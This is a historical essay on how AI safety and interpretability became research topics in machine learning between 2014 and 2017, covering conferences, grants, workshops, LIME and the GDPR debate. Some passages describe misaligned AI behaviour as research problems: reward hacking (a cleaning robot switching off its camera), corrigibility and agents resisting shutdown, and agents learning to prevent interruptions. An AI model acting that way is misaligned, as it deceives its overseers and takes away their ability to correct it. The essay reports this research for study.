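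This seemed ridiculous to the people who built speech and image recognition, Neil Lawrence recalled in *machine learning futures 1* (2016). Lawrence, a machine-learning professor who had helped run NIPS, discussed it with a few colleagues at the banquet after the December 2014 conference. They disagreed about what the real issues were, and Lawrence worried mainly about data and privacy. But they all thought they should join the debate, because otherwise someone else would speak for them.

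### San Juan, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation founded in Boston in 2014, held a conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers admitted no journalists and asked participants not to repeat what anyone had said. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), it funded the conference together with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

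The group photograph shows about 80 people. They included Stuart Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel on long-term AI with Eric Horvitz. Tom Mitchell, who helped organise the 1980 workshop that grew into ICML, gave a talk, as did Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, sat on a panel. Bostrom and several staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also attended. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also include a few doctoral students, such as Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford.

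Only one of the four themed sessions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about machines that improve themselves beyond human control. The other three covered jobs and the economy, how and when researchers might build human-level AI, and law and ethics.

The conference produced an open letter, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and a longer document on research priorities. The document grouped the technical work under four headings: verification (whether engineers built the system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security (protection against attackers) and control (whether people can still correct the system once it is running). All four apply to a self-driving car as much as to a superintelligence. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) calls the conference a landmark and reports that more than 8,000 people eventually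 signed the letter.

The signatures are only weak evidence of concern about superintelligence. Hardly anyone opposes robust and beneficial AI, and even a researcher who thought superintelligence absurd could have signed. Musk read more into the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, and gave $10 million for research.

### Thirty-seven grants

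Nearly 300 teams applied for grants from the Future of Life Institute. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million, in a press release that Kumar (2015) reposted as *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, contributed $1,186,000 of this. Its staff thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and described the competition as the first to offer grants explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

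The list in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* has 32 research projects, one policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge ($1.5 million), and four grants for meetings and teaching (about $449,000 together). The institute did not count how many winners worked in machine learning. Going by the project summaries, five of the 32 projects were squarely about the mistakes of learned models:

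- Dietterich wanted systems that act cautiously when they meet something their designers never thought of.
- Fuxin Li studied image classifiers that fail after changes to a picture too small for a person to see, and how such a classifier could estimate its own confidence.
- Percy Liang wanted systems that can detect when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.
- Benjamin Rubinstein planned tools to test how easily an attacker can fool a learning system or corrupt its training data.
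- Brian Ziebart proposed to make predictions from the worst case that is still compatible with past data, so that a program becomes less confident in unfamiliar situations.

A looser count of the machine-learning grants comes to about ten. It adds Stefano Ermon and Adrian Weller, who worked on probabilistic models, and three projects on how a machine could work out what people want, led by Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano. The remaining two-thirds of the programme's grants went to work on law, economics, weapons, forecasting, formal logic and other parts of AI, although the programme is credited with bringing safety into machine learning.

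The grant terms may have been part of the reason. The institute told finalists, on reviewers' advice, that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and it capped overheads at 15%. Open Philanthropy's staff suspected that these terms drove away some strong applicants from leading institutions, and noted that deep learning, the fastest-growing part of the field, was under-represented. Many of the three-year projects received around $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student.

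After a year and a half, the institute credited the grants with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, including workshops in which a grantee only took part. Open Philanthropy wrote in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that it had become more worried about proposals that mention safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. It singled out the workshop Steinhardt ran at ICML in 2016, with support from the grant, as good for the field, but added that Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers.

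### "Algorithms Among Us" and the ethics workshops

Three of the guests in San Juan, Michael Osborne, Adrian Weller and Murray Shanahan, brought the discussion to NIPS in December 2015. The organisers feared that large topics such as deep learning would swamp the main conference that year, so they revived the symposium, a longer format last used in 2011. They picked three proposals, including Osborne, Weller and Shanahan's *Algorithms Among Us*.

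The symposium ran from 3 p.m. to 9 p.m. on 10 December 2015 in Montreal. The organisers' description, *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), lists privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as its main subjects and leaves out superintelligence. It also justifies the event on the grounds that machine-learning researchers should take part in public debate "so as not to become the victim of it", as had happened to genetic engineering. Dietterich spoke in the opening session, and the Future of Life Institute was a co-sponsor, as Conn (2015) announced in *NIPS Symposium 2015*. Lawrence wrote that the audience received the event warmly.

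AAAI, whose annual conference covers all of AI and had more room for philosophy, offered a second route. In January 2015, three weeks after San Juan, it hosted a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas. Nate Soares and three colleagues, most of them from MIRI, presented "Corrigibility" there, a paper on how to design an agent that has no incentive to resist when its programmers try to correct it or switch it off. This is hard because an agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches it off. AAAI hosted further workshops, titled "AI, Ethics, and Society", in 2016 and 2017.

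In February 2018 AAAI and the ACM started a conference on the subject, AIES, with reviewed papers and its own proceedings. It met in New Orleans, three weeks before the first FAT* in New York. The invited speakers included a labour economist, a civil-liberties lawyer and two researchers who had asked the public whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. AIES has met nearly every year since, and Belfield's paper on activism appeared there in 2020. But it covered AI and society in general, and someone who wanted to reach the people training neural networks still had to go to NIPS or ICML.

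### Was it too early to worry?

Many of those people thought the subject premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked the fellows of AAAI, its most honoured members, when they expected superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% thought it would take more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not see a threat.

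Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*, that a distant date does not make a risk small, and that Bostrom had never claimed the date was near. Their argument was the stronger one, because Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and drew a conclusion about whether it would be dangerous. Russell later answered Ng's comparison by saying that the field was more like an expedition already taking everyone to Mars, with no plan for what they would breathe. He also made the positive case to technical audiences. In a 2016 keynote published by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), he called for AI to reorient towards "provably beneficial systems" and went through the arguments of those who saw no need to.

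A stronger objection than the one about dates was that in 2015 there was no such system to study. Even a researcher who accepted the risk might ask what anyone could do about it. Any result might turn out to be irrelevant to the machines people eventually built, and Open Philanthropy's staff named this as the main risk to their own grant.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published in June 2016, was the most influential answer. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. The other three were Steinhardt at Stanford, Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI, a laboratory then six months old. Amodei had already sat on the grant programme's review panel, Christiano had one of its grants, and Steinhardt was collaborating with Liang, who had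 another.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) agreed with critics that talk of extreme scenarios can become speculative and imprecise, and said the problem could be discussed without such scenarios. It focused instead on accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results when designers choose the wrong objective, train a system carelessly or make some other mistake in building it. It illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

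| Problem | Source of the trouble | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The reward covers one task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way through |
| Reward hacking | The reward has a loophole | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want costs too much to do often | Throw away a lost phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
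| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error includes dangerous trials | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned worries into research problems, as its treatment of side effects shows. A designer can penalise a cleaning robot for breaking a vase but cannot list everything the robot might break. One general remedy is to penalise change itself. The designer subtracts *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) from the reward, where *d* measures the difference between the office's current state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. The robot will then leave the vase alone, but it will also try to stop anyone else from moving a chair, because that too increases *d*.

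The designer might therefore compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This comparison excludes changes the robot did not cause, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The measure *d* also depends on how the designer describes the office, so a spinning fan could count as either constant or always changing.

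Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising a robot for having too much influence, using an existing measure called empowerment. Roughly, it measures, in bits, how many different futures an agent can reliably bring about. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. They acknowledged that none of these proposals works as it stands. However, each has a flaw that a student can state exactly and try to fix in a small simulation.

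Two of the five problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, already had a sizeable literature, and reviewing it takes up much of their sections in the paper. There was far less on side effects and reward hacking, which were closer to what Bostrom and MIRI had been writing about. By listing all five together and illustrating them with the same robot, Amodei and colleagues made the unfamiliar problems look related to the established ones. They also expected more trouble as AI improved, because systems were starting to act instead of merely recommending, in more complicated surroundings and with less supervision.

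The translation did not fully capture Bostrom's most alarming cases, in which a machine understands perfectly well what its makers intended and works against them anyway. An office robot that hides its messes is a mild version of this, and nothing in the paper shows that a remedy that works on the robot would also work on a machine cleverer than its designers. Amodei and colleagues only predicted that the same basic difficulties would become more important as AI advanced.

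### Reliable machine learning in the wild

On 23 June 2016, two days after *Concrete Problems* appeared online, Steinhardt and five others held a workshop at ICML in New York called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", the first in a series.

| Held with | Date and place | Organisers | Main subjects in the call or description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 23 June 2016, New York | Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang, Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor, Weller | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
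| NIPS | 9 December 2016, Barcelona | Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Weller, David Duvenaud, Liang | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring |
| ICML | 11 August 2017, Sydney | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Smitha Milli, Weller | The same five (with "value alignment" for "value learning"), reward hacking, human factors |
| NIPS, as "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" | 9 December 2017, Long Beach | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, David Krueger, Anca Dragan | Learning what people want, reliability, the limits of human and machine reasoning |

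The connection to San Juan is clear. Steinhardt, Dietterich and Weller had all been there, and they and Liang had all won grants. Critch and Taylor worked at MIRI. Steinhardt's first call for papers, though, opens with a question any engineer might ask, which is whether a system with a good record will keep working on new or even hostile inputs. The call mentions self-driving cars and surgical assistants, and MIRI appears only as an affiliation after two names. The only echo of the open letter is the hope that AI systems will be "robust and beneficial in the long run".

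For the meeting in Barcelona, Steinhardt's second call invited researchers in security, causal inference and human-robot interaction to help build "reliability engineering for machine learning". The organisers chose speakers to match. NeurIPS lists Doug Tygar, a specialist in computer security at Berkeley, among the invited speakers, and the panel discussed *What are the challenges to making machine learning reliable in practice?*

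The submission rules for the Sydney workshop suited people with unfinished work. According to the *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (2017), the organisers asked for papers of up to four pages, did not require anonymity, and set two deadlines a month apart so that people who had to arrange travel could get early confirmation.

### The same classifier by day and by night

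Distribution shift was the subject that all these workshops had in common, and a small invented example shows why it interested such different people. Suppose a program that looks for pedestrians is right on 95% of daytime images and 60% of night images. Its makers test it on a collection in which 5% of the images show night. Its accuracy is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9325, or 93.25%.

They then sell it to a taxi company whose cars drive as much by night as by day. Now the accuracy is

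0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.775, or 77.5%.

The program is unchanged, but it makes more than three times as many mistakes. The makers could easily have missed the weakness, because in a test of 2,000 images, only 40 of the program's 135 mistakes would be at night.

Each of the workshop's headings corresponds to a way of dealing with this. Robustness means raising the 60%. Adaptation means retraining once the cars begin to drive at night. Awareness means the program itself recognises a dark image as one it is unreliable on. Monitoring means a person can see the accuracy falling and step in.

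This is still a mild case, because the makers had some night images and could have measured the 60%. If the cars meet thick fog and the collection has no images of it, the makers have no figure to put into the sum. In the first call, Steinhardt asked specifically about such cases, in which training data and real data do not overlap at all.

Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016), in *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, a set of slides for the Future of Life Institute's grantees, connected large changes in a program's data to the long-term risks of AI. Standard theory assumes that a program will meet the same kind of data in use as in training, and the usual refinements allow only small differences. A program that errs on 1% of cases may be acceptable if the cases arrive at random, but an attacker will look for that 1%. An AI agent that searches for the highest-scoring action may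 do the same, since an error in the scoring can make an action score far too high.

One remedy researchers proposed was to let a program answer "don't know". In principle, the program answers only if every model that fits the training data perfectly gives the same answer. Checking them all takes too long, so it picks two at random and declines to answer if they differ. The researchers tried this on questions about geography, such as the population of Texas. The guarantee that the program's answers are correct depends on the assumption that some model in the set is always right. That assumption is hard to meet outside a small test, and they ended by asking whether they could weaken it.

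An ICML reviewer could judge this work as statistics without having an opinion about superintelligence, even if the funder saw the work as a first step towards controlling it.

### What the word "reliable" gained and hid

CSER, which helped pay for the Barcelona workshop, reported "29 cutting-edge papers in AI safety" on its website and explained that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. But Steinhardt's call for the workshop uses the word "safety" in reference to self-driving cars and surgical assistants.

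The organisers also seem to have described the workshop differently to different readers. The call that Steinhardt sent to a mailing list included "value learning", or how a machine can learn what people care about, as one of five subjects. The abstract on the NeurIPS site, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists only the other four. The following summer, the full call included value alignment and reward hacking, but ICML's abstract, also titled *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, mentions neither. Someone browsing the conference programme would have seen a workshop about robust statistics. The organisers may have left the other subjects out of tact, or they may have written the abstracts first or kept them short.

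The wording brought in people who would probably have skipped a workshop on superintelligence, including security researchers who had studied attacks on learning systems for years and knew things that MIRI's staff did not. The wording also let doctoral students contribute without taking a public position on a subject that senior people mocked, and it held the work to a standard that outsiders could check.

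The call thanked its three sponsors by name, including one with "existential risk" in its title, so it would be unfair to call this concealment. But the wording makes the growth of the field hard to measure. CSER apparently counted every paper at the workshop as AI safety, including any by authors who had come to talk about corrupted data and had never heard of CSER. A stricter definition would give a lower number, but nobody seems to have published such a count. Open Philanthropy worried about old projects under new names, but a sponsor can also put a new name on other people's work. CSER's claim that the workshops embedded safety in the field is plausible, but CSER was a sponsor describing its own success.

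### From "reliable" to "aligned"

By the end of 2017 the organisers felt able to be more direct. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues began *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* with the idea that an autonomous agent must share the objectives of the people it affects, and asked how to design systems that fit the values "of society at large". Reliability was now one of the workshop's three topics. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, attended and, in *Deep Safety* (2018), called it a more long-term version of the earlier workshops.

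Her two favourite talks both connected the subject to an established field. In *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, Ian Goodfellow discussed adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a program go wrong. They are a danger today because an attacker could use them against a self-driving car. He added that an advanced agent might find them by accident. If it learns from examples which outcomes people like, then searches for the outcome with the highest score, it may choose one that its model of our wishes rates wrongly. Telling the agent to be careful when unsure does not help, because an adversarial example can make a program extremely confident in a wrong answer.

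Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, compared a reward function to a contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers everything that might happen, and the parties have reasons to exploit the gaps. Krakovna thought the problem was harder with machines, because people who sign a contract share some common sense that an artificial agent lacks. Other speakers included Jan Leike, with *Learning Reward Functions* (2017), and Owain Evans, with *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017).

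The same ideas had also reached the main track, which mattered more for careers. Krakovna described four papers from that year's proceedings. In one, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed a person two short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to the goal. The program learned a reward from many of these choices, then learned to do a backflip, which the person could recognise but might not have been able to demonstrate. The method addressed the problem of scalable oversight and needed far less human feedback than earlier methods.

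"Inverse Reward Design", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treated the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as an order. Suppose a designer tests a robot only on grass and paths, and it later meets lava. The reward contains no information about lava, so the robot treats it as equally likely that the designer would want it to seek, avoid or ignore lava, and goes around it to be safe. Krakovna pointed out that a robot designed this way would avoid gold as well as lava, if both were new to it. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had also tested the method only in toy settings.

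The other two were more theoretical. One group proved how many mistakes a machine must make before it learns preferences that hold across many tasks. Another studied what happens when people interrupt one of several agents. If a self-driving car often gets stuck behind another car that people keep stopping, it may learn to prevent those stops, even though it does not try to avoid being stopped itself.

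Krakovna came home thinking that near-term safety was "now mainstream" and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". She had reason to be hopeful, since her institute had worked on this for three years and spent several million dollars on it. Her category of near-term safety was also very broad. Her examples were a keynote on fairness, workshops on security and a debate about interpretability, and many of the people behind them would not have said they worked on AI safety.

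## How did transparency become a research topic?

Most of the organisers of the December 2017 interpretability debate had not come to the subject through FAT/ML or the safety workshops. FAT/ML had included transparency in its name since 2014, but used the word largely to mean openness towards the people a system is used to judge. The debate's organisers worked on interpretability, the technical side of transparency.

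### Secret models and incomprehensible ones

A model can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, or because it is too complicated for anyone to follow. Secrecy was the issue in the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin judge had used a COMPAS score in sentencing him, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a calculation that Northpointe would not show him. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016, though it required written warnings about the program's limits in future cases. Disclosure would not have helped him much if the program had been a large neural network, because someone can read every number in such a network and still not know why it rejected a loan application.

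The founders of FAT/ML were interested in both secrecy and interpretability. At a 2014 meeting, Hardt and Barocas asked whether a classifier can be powerful and still easy to interpret, while Felten and Kroll presented a cryptographic scheme that dealt only with secrecy.

Interpretability researchers most often told a story from medicine. In the 1990s, a project on the cost of health care trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors treated asthmatic patients so aggressively that they survived more often than others. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who needed that treatment. Rich Caruana had trained the project's most accurate model, a neural network, but advised against using it on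 patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could check what else it had learned. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, still called such models dangerous in medicine despite their accuracy.

### The workshops

Been Kim helped organise four of the five events in the table below. According to ICML, Kim was at the Allen Institute for AI when she started the Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) with Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM.

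| Event | Date and place | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| WHI, at ICML | 23 June 2016, New York | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney |
| Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems, a NIPS workshop | 9 December 2016, Barcelona | Andrew Gordon Wilson, Kim, William Herlands |
| WHI, at ICML | 10 August 2017, Sydney | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney, Adrian Weller |
| Interpretable Machine Learning, a NIPS symposium | 7 December 2017, Long Beach | Wilson, Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard, Caruana, Herlands |
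| WHI, at ICML | 14 July 2018, Stockholm | Kim, Varshney, Weller |

Each of these 2016 workshops clashed with one of Steinhardt's workshops on reliable machine learning, held on the same day in the same city, and in 2018 WHI overlapped with the first day of FAT/ML. Some people took part in both. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) list Percy Liang, who was helping to run Steinhardt's workshop that day, among the invited speakers, along with Hanna Wallach of FAT/ML, Caruana, the economist Susan Athey and the psychologist Jacob Feldman.

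WHI published 24 papers in 2016, nine in the 2017 *Proceedings* and 17 in the 2018 *Proceedings*. The drop in 2017 may only reflect the long trip to Sydney, where the workshop met that year. One of the nine, "Interpretable Active Learning", later appeared at the first FAT* conference. Another described a way to measure how much each input contributes to the output of a group of decision trees, an early version of the widely used method now called SHAP. By then, work on transparency could also advance a researcher's career. Pang Wei Koh, who spoke in Sydney, had just won a best-paper award with Liang in ICML's main track for a way to trace a prediction back to the training examples that most influenced it.

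The NIPS organisers changed their reasons for caring about interpretability within a year. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, the abstract for Barcelona, lists understanding data better and building more effective models as goals. It uses the example of a crime-prediction program that might teach analysts something about the causes of crime. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the abstract for Long Beach, keeps that example and adds self-driving cars, "safe AI" and AI ethics.

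### How LIME explains a prediction

The best-known method of these years came from the University of Washington. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME explains one prediction at a time and works with any classifier, because it never looks inside. Suppose a program guesses whether a message comes from a discussion group for atheists or one for Christians. To explain its guess about one message, LIME takes these steps:

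1. It makes many altered copies of the message by deleting words at random.
2. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the probability that comes out.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum with one coefficient for each of a few words.
5. It shows the user those words and coefficients.

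In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

where the sum runs over the altered copies *z*, *f* is the classifier and *π*(*z*) is the weight. A penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of words small.

Here is an invented case with only two words that matter, "God" and "Host". The classifier gives the full message a 60% probability of being atheist. Without "Host" the figure is 35%, without "God" 65%, and without either 40%. All four results fit

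*g* = 0.40 + 0.25 × Host − 0.05 × God,

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if deleted. The classifier therefore relies five times as heavily on "Host" as on "God", which is absurd for its purpose.

On the web page *LIME*, Ribeiro describes a classifier made of 500 decision trees that classified 92.4% of the test messages correctly. Anyone judging it by accuracy would have trusted it. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Host" and "Posting", which come from message headers and happened to be more common in one group's archive.

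Ribeiro and his colleagues also tested LIME on people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The experiment was small, and the researchers had planted the error for the students to find, but few others at the time tested explanations on people at all.

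TREPAN had queried a neural network with invented cases twenty years earlier, and LIME's inventors acknowledged its influence in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), their paper for WHI. TREPAN builds one tree to imitate the whole network, whereas LIME's sum holds only for inputs close to a single message. This makes it possible to explain very complicated models, but the user has to decide how close the inputs must be. LIME works by changing what its inventors, in O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, call "components that make sense to humans", such as words or patches of a picture, even if the classifier works with something else.

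### What did "interpretable" mean?

At the same workshop in New York, Zachary Lipton of the University of California, San Diego, questioned whether the subject existed. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), he complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that they wanted interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Many wanted it so that they could trust a model, for example, but if trust means confidence that the model is accurate, an accuracy test should be enough. Lipton thought people ask for an interpretation when the test does not measure everything they care about, such as whether a hiring program is legal as well as productive.

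He then distinguished two things that had shared the name. A transparent model is one whose workings a person can understand. A post-hoc explanation is extra information about a model that people may still not understand. Examples include LIME's list of words, a heat map over a picture, and the similar past tumours that a doctor's program points to.

Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or the way it learns. Lipton called a model simulatable if a person could work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if every input and number in it had a meaning. He used the term algorithmic transparency for cases where we understand the training procedure, for example because someone has proved that it always arrives at the same solution.

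By these distinctions, linear formulas are not always more interpretable than neural networks, though many people believe they are. A linear formula has algorithmic transparency, but nobody can simulate one with ten thousand inputs, and a small neural network may be easier to work through. The weights in a linear formula can also mislead. Vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the formula also includes age and weak immunity, because the people most at risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

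Lipton was most worried about post-hoc explanations, which are produced after a decision and may not reflect how it was made. People give them all the time. For example, admissions officers who praise an applicant's "leadership" may be hiding discrimination, perhaps even from themselves. Similarly, engineers who train a program to produce explanations that users like may get explanations that are plausible but misleading. Lipton added that almost nobody had worked on explanations that would help a person contest a decision, though FAT/ML's idea of transparency required them.

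Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, made a similar complaint in Barcelona that December. In the abstract of her talk, *Why Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez, 2016), she compared asking for interpretability to asking for "good predictions", a reasonable wish that is too vague to test. Two months later, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed a remedy. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They argued that some systems don't need it, such as a machine that sorts letters by postcode, because mistakes do little harm and the problem is well understood. It is needed when designers cannot fully specify the problem, because they cannot list every way a car might crash or write down everything they mean by "fair".

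They distinguished this kind of gap from ordinary uncertainty. An engineer can calculate how uncertain a missile's location is, but can't quantify the effect of a form of discrimination they forgot to consider. An explanation may reveal the omission.

Their main contribution was a scheme for testing explanations at three levels.

| Level | Participants | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task, or part of it | Doctors make diagnoses with the help of the explanations |
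| Human-grounded | Anyone | A simplified task | People see an explanation and a new input, and predict what the model will do |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal measure that stands in for understanding | A researcher shows that a decision tree is smaller than its rivals |

Tests on real tasks give the best evidence but cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended that these tests compare the program's explanations with ones people had written. Tests without people are cheap, but they mean little unless earlier work has shown that the formal measure tracks what people understand. Craven and Shavlik had tested TREPAN only in this way, while the wolf experiment was human-grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested building a large table of how well each method works on each real task and looking for patterns, though they admitted that every cell would require an expensive experiment.

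In August 2017, Kim used an ICML tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, to teach the framework she had developed with Doshi-Velez (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017). Tutorials were for established subjects, and interpretability had gone from a workshop talk to a tutorial in eight months, although it still had no agreed definition.

### The "right to explanation"

Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim all mentioned a new European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as a reason to hurry. The European Union had adopted it in April 2016, and it would apply from May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of Oxford told the WHI audience in New York that the law would in effect create a "right to explanation", letting people ask why an algorithm had made a decision. They pointed to articles of the law that entitle a person to "meaningful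 information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. They expected difficulties for industry and plenty of work for computer scientists.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied at the end of 2016 that the right did not exist. The article on automated decisions lets a person demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, but does not mention an explanation. Only Recital 71, in the law's non-binding preamble, mentions one. The European Parliament had wanted it in the article itself, but the negotiators moved it, so the omission looked deliberate. Wachter and her colleagues concluded that people had at most a right to be told in general terms how a system works. Even that right covered only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, so a bank might avoid it by having an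 employee approve each refusal.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, in a paper they also presented at the first FAT*. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, and that nobody can contest a decision without some idea of the reasons for it. They also doubted that one can separate explaining a system in general from explaining a particular decision, since anyone who knows the rules and the inputs can work out the result.

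Wachter and her colleagues had the stronger argument about the text of the article, but the Court of Justice of the European Union later came closer to Selbst and Powles's view. In February 2025 it ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complicated formula did not meet this requirement. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed such "counterfactual" explanations in 2017, for example "with an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan".

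Machine-learning researchers could hear about such questions from lawyers at "Machine Learning and the Law", a NIPS symposium in Barcelona on 8 December 2016. Weller, who had helped to organise "Algorithms Among Us" the year before, ran it with Thomas Grant, Conrad McDonnell and Jatinder Singh. According to NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and the Law*, they wanted to inform researchers about current legislation, starting with the GDPR, and to discuss privacy, liability, transparency and fairness. CSER, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the law firm Clifford Chance sponsored the symposium. In *NIPS ML in the Law symposium 2016 notes*, one attendee, gcr (2017), worried that "tech folks" tend to come in from outside and try to fix everything, when lawyers had been studying discrimination for decades.

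### The Pentagon's programme

The largest sum came from DARPA, the American military's research agency, which announced a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, or XAI, in August 2016. Work began in May 2017. Press reports put the cost at about $75 million over four years, roughly ten times what the Future of Life Institute had given out in its 37 grants. David Gunning, who ran the programme, wanted analysts and soldiers to be able to tell when to rely on a system's recommendation. Eleven teams built systems that generated explanations of their output, and another team studied the psychology of explanation.

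DARPA made the teams test their systems on people, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had urged. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported studies with more than 12,000 participants. The results fell short of the programme's hopes but added to what was known in 2016. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations helped them do better only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of reading one could cancel the benefit.

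### Do we need interpretability at all?

In December 2017 the Long Beach symposium drew an audience of more than 3,000, by one attendee's estimate. Its proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), contain 25 papers. In "Distill-and-Compare", Caruana and colleagues showed how an outsider might examine a program whose workings are secret. They trained one readable model to imitate the program's scores and another to predict the actual outcomes, then looked for differences between the two models. They tried this on COMPAS, among other programs, so they were using interpretability for FAT/ML's kind of transparency.

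The evening's main event was a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability. Caruana and Simard, both of Microsoft, argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell. NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) leaves Weinberger out of the title. LeCun compared models to medicines. He said that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they trust a drug because it has passed its trials. Caruana cited the pneumonia patients in reply.

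LeCun's comparison with drug trials is better than it sounds, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then compare the results. A machine-learning test usually checks a model against old records. The pneumonia model would have passed such a test, because asthmatic patients in the records did survive more often. A proper hospital trial would have exposed the mistake but harmed some patients, whereas a doctor reading the model's rules could spot it quickly. Testing could therefore replace interpretability in principle, but few people who deployed models in 2017 tested them in such trials.

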